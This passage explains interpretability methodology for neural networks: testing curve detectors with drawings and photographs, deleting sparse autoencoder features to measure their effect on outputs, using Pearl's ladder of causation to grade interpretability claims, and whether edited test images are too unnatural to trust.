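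Real photographs can also correct a conclusion based on drawings. A neuron in the next layer seemed to detect upward curves, but it also responded to curves at two other angles. Its dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so the researchers concluded that it detects tilted circles.

The study also had limits. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" summarises its behaviour well but doesn't reliably predict its response to any single picture. Olah and colleagues say that the evidence doesn't exclude a rare second cause. The work also took months rather than the expected week, even though curves are unusually easy to draw. Olah and colleagues suggest testing a dog detector by rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from different angles.

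### What drives a feature and what the feature does

Researchers test what in the input makes a unit or feature activate by changing the input and measuring the activation. They test the feature's effect on the network's output separately, by changing the feature and measuring the output. DeepMind (2018) treated these as separate measurements, comparing how clear a neuron's response pattern was with how much worse the network performed without it.

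Ji and colleagues found that one ResNet-50 neuron responded mainly to cats' eyes, and that deleting it reduced accuracy mainly on cats and their relatives. The second result doesn't confirm the first, because deleting a neuron that responded to whiskers might reduce accuracy on the same classes.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied output effects for features that are about as easy to describe as features can be. Each one activates mainly on a single word and its close variants. To delete feature $i$, they subtracted its contribution from the language model's activations $h$:

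$$h' = h - f_i\,w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's activation and $w_i$ is its direction. They then recorded how much the model's score for that word changed, and compared this with the effect of deleting other features of similar strength.

In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of language model and autoencoder, deleting the single-word features lowered the score for the word significantly more than deleting the others did. The size of the effect varied a lot. For numbers, 58% of deletions changed the score by more than 0.1, but for ordinary nouns only 13% did. A researcher could therefore know exactly which noun activates a feature and still find that deleting the feature hardly affects the score for that noun.

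The measure is also narrow. When the feature is active on a word, the model is predicting the next word, which is seldom the same one. A deletion might change this prediction in important ways without much effect on the measure.

The effect of deleting a feature also depends on its layer. In one autoencoder family for Gemma 2 2B, the average change was −0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.26 in the last quarter. Early deletions caused more disruption in the layers that followed, so a feature with a small direct effect on the output can still affect later layers.

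Other features may also compensate for a deleted one. When a feature was deleted from an autoencoder in the LlamaScope family, its associated word stayed close to its old rank among the model's candidates in 96% to 98% of cases. For the GemmaScope family on two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62% to 71%. Cho and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how researchers train each family. The language models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the autoencoder's effect. But features for the same words from two families also had different effects on the same Gemma models.

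The purpose determines whether a feature's input causes or output effects matter more. Someone who uses a feature to detect dangerous requests needs to know what activates it, and can ignore its effect on the output. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by switching off the feature needs to know that effect.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about neural networks. Associations describe what occurs together. Interventions show what happens on average when someone changes something. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence of one kind doesn't by itself support a claim of a later kind. Applied to common methods, this gives:

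| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| A description predicts a feature's activations on new text | The description separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't | That the feature stands for the concept named |
| A classifier can read a concept from the activations | The information is there | That the model uses it |
| Switching off some components changes behaviour on the test prompts | That intervention has an effect on those prompts | That these components are the only mechanism |
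| Adding a direction to the activations makes refusals more common | The direction can be used to control refusals | That the model itself represents refusal this way |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. The estimate of half is uncertain because words such as "encodes" are vague, so two people labelling the same evidence may disagree about how strong a claim is.

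The same scheme helps with causes in the input. Nine photographs of lawn mowers support the claim that mowers and high activations occur together. Removing mowers from 200 photographs supports a claim about the average effect of doing so. It is a counterfactual claim that a unit activated on a particular photograph because of the mower.

Joshi and colleagues stress that anyone posing a counterfactual must say what stays fixed. A network's activation is easy to calculate once every pixel of the alternative picture is specified. But "the same photograph without the mower" doesn't specify every pixel, because the gap could contain short grass, long grass or a flower bed. The choice doesn't matter if the activation is low for every reasonable filling. Otherwise, the researcher should report which filling they used.

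### Are edited inputs too unnatural?

The main objection to all these tests is that a network may respond oddly to pictures unlike any in its training data. If the activation falls when a grey square covers a mower, the reason may be that the mower is hidden or that the square itself affects the network. This objection applies to the experiments in which people predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph, and to those that tested sparse autoencoder features by inserting patches into a blank image.

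The objection is strongest when an edit lowers the activation, because many kinds of disturbance could do that, and weaker when the activation stays high. If a mower on bare concrete, or even on a plain white background, activates the unit as strongly as a mower on a lawn, unfamiliarity could explain the result only if it happened to raise the activation by as much as losing the grass lowered it. Drawn curves are very unlike photographs, but they activated the curve detectors strongly and mainly at the predicted orientations, which unfamiliarity alone wouldn't produce.

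An editing model produces a more natural picture than a grey square does, but it may also change the light, the lawn or the resolution, whereas the square changes only the pixels under it. Researchers can reduce this problem by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited area, at the original resolution. This may leave a visible join, so they should copy the pixels back in a control edit too.

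Another reply is that testing a cause sometimes requires unnatural pictures. If mowers always stand on grass in the training data, any picture that separates the mower from the grass will be unfamiliar to the network. The argument that Janzing and colleagues made about feature attribution applies here too. An auditor who worries about unusual inputs also can't dismiss a response because the input is unusual.

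This reply doesn't justify every edit, though, because some researchers only want to know how the classifier will behave on photographs of gardens. For that purpose, real photographs of the rarer combinations, such as mowers in a shop and lawns without mowers, are a useful check. If the neuron responds differently to these than to the edited pictures, the researcher should look for an artefact in the edits and for something else in the shop that could affect the neuron before choosing a label.
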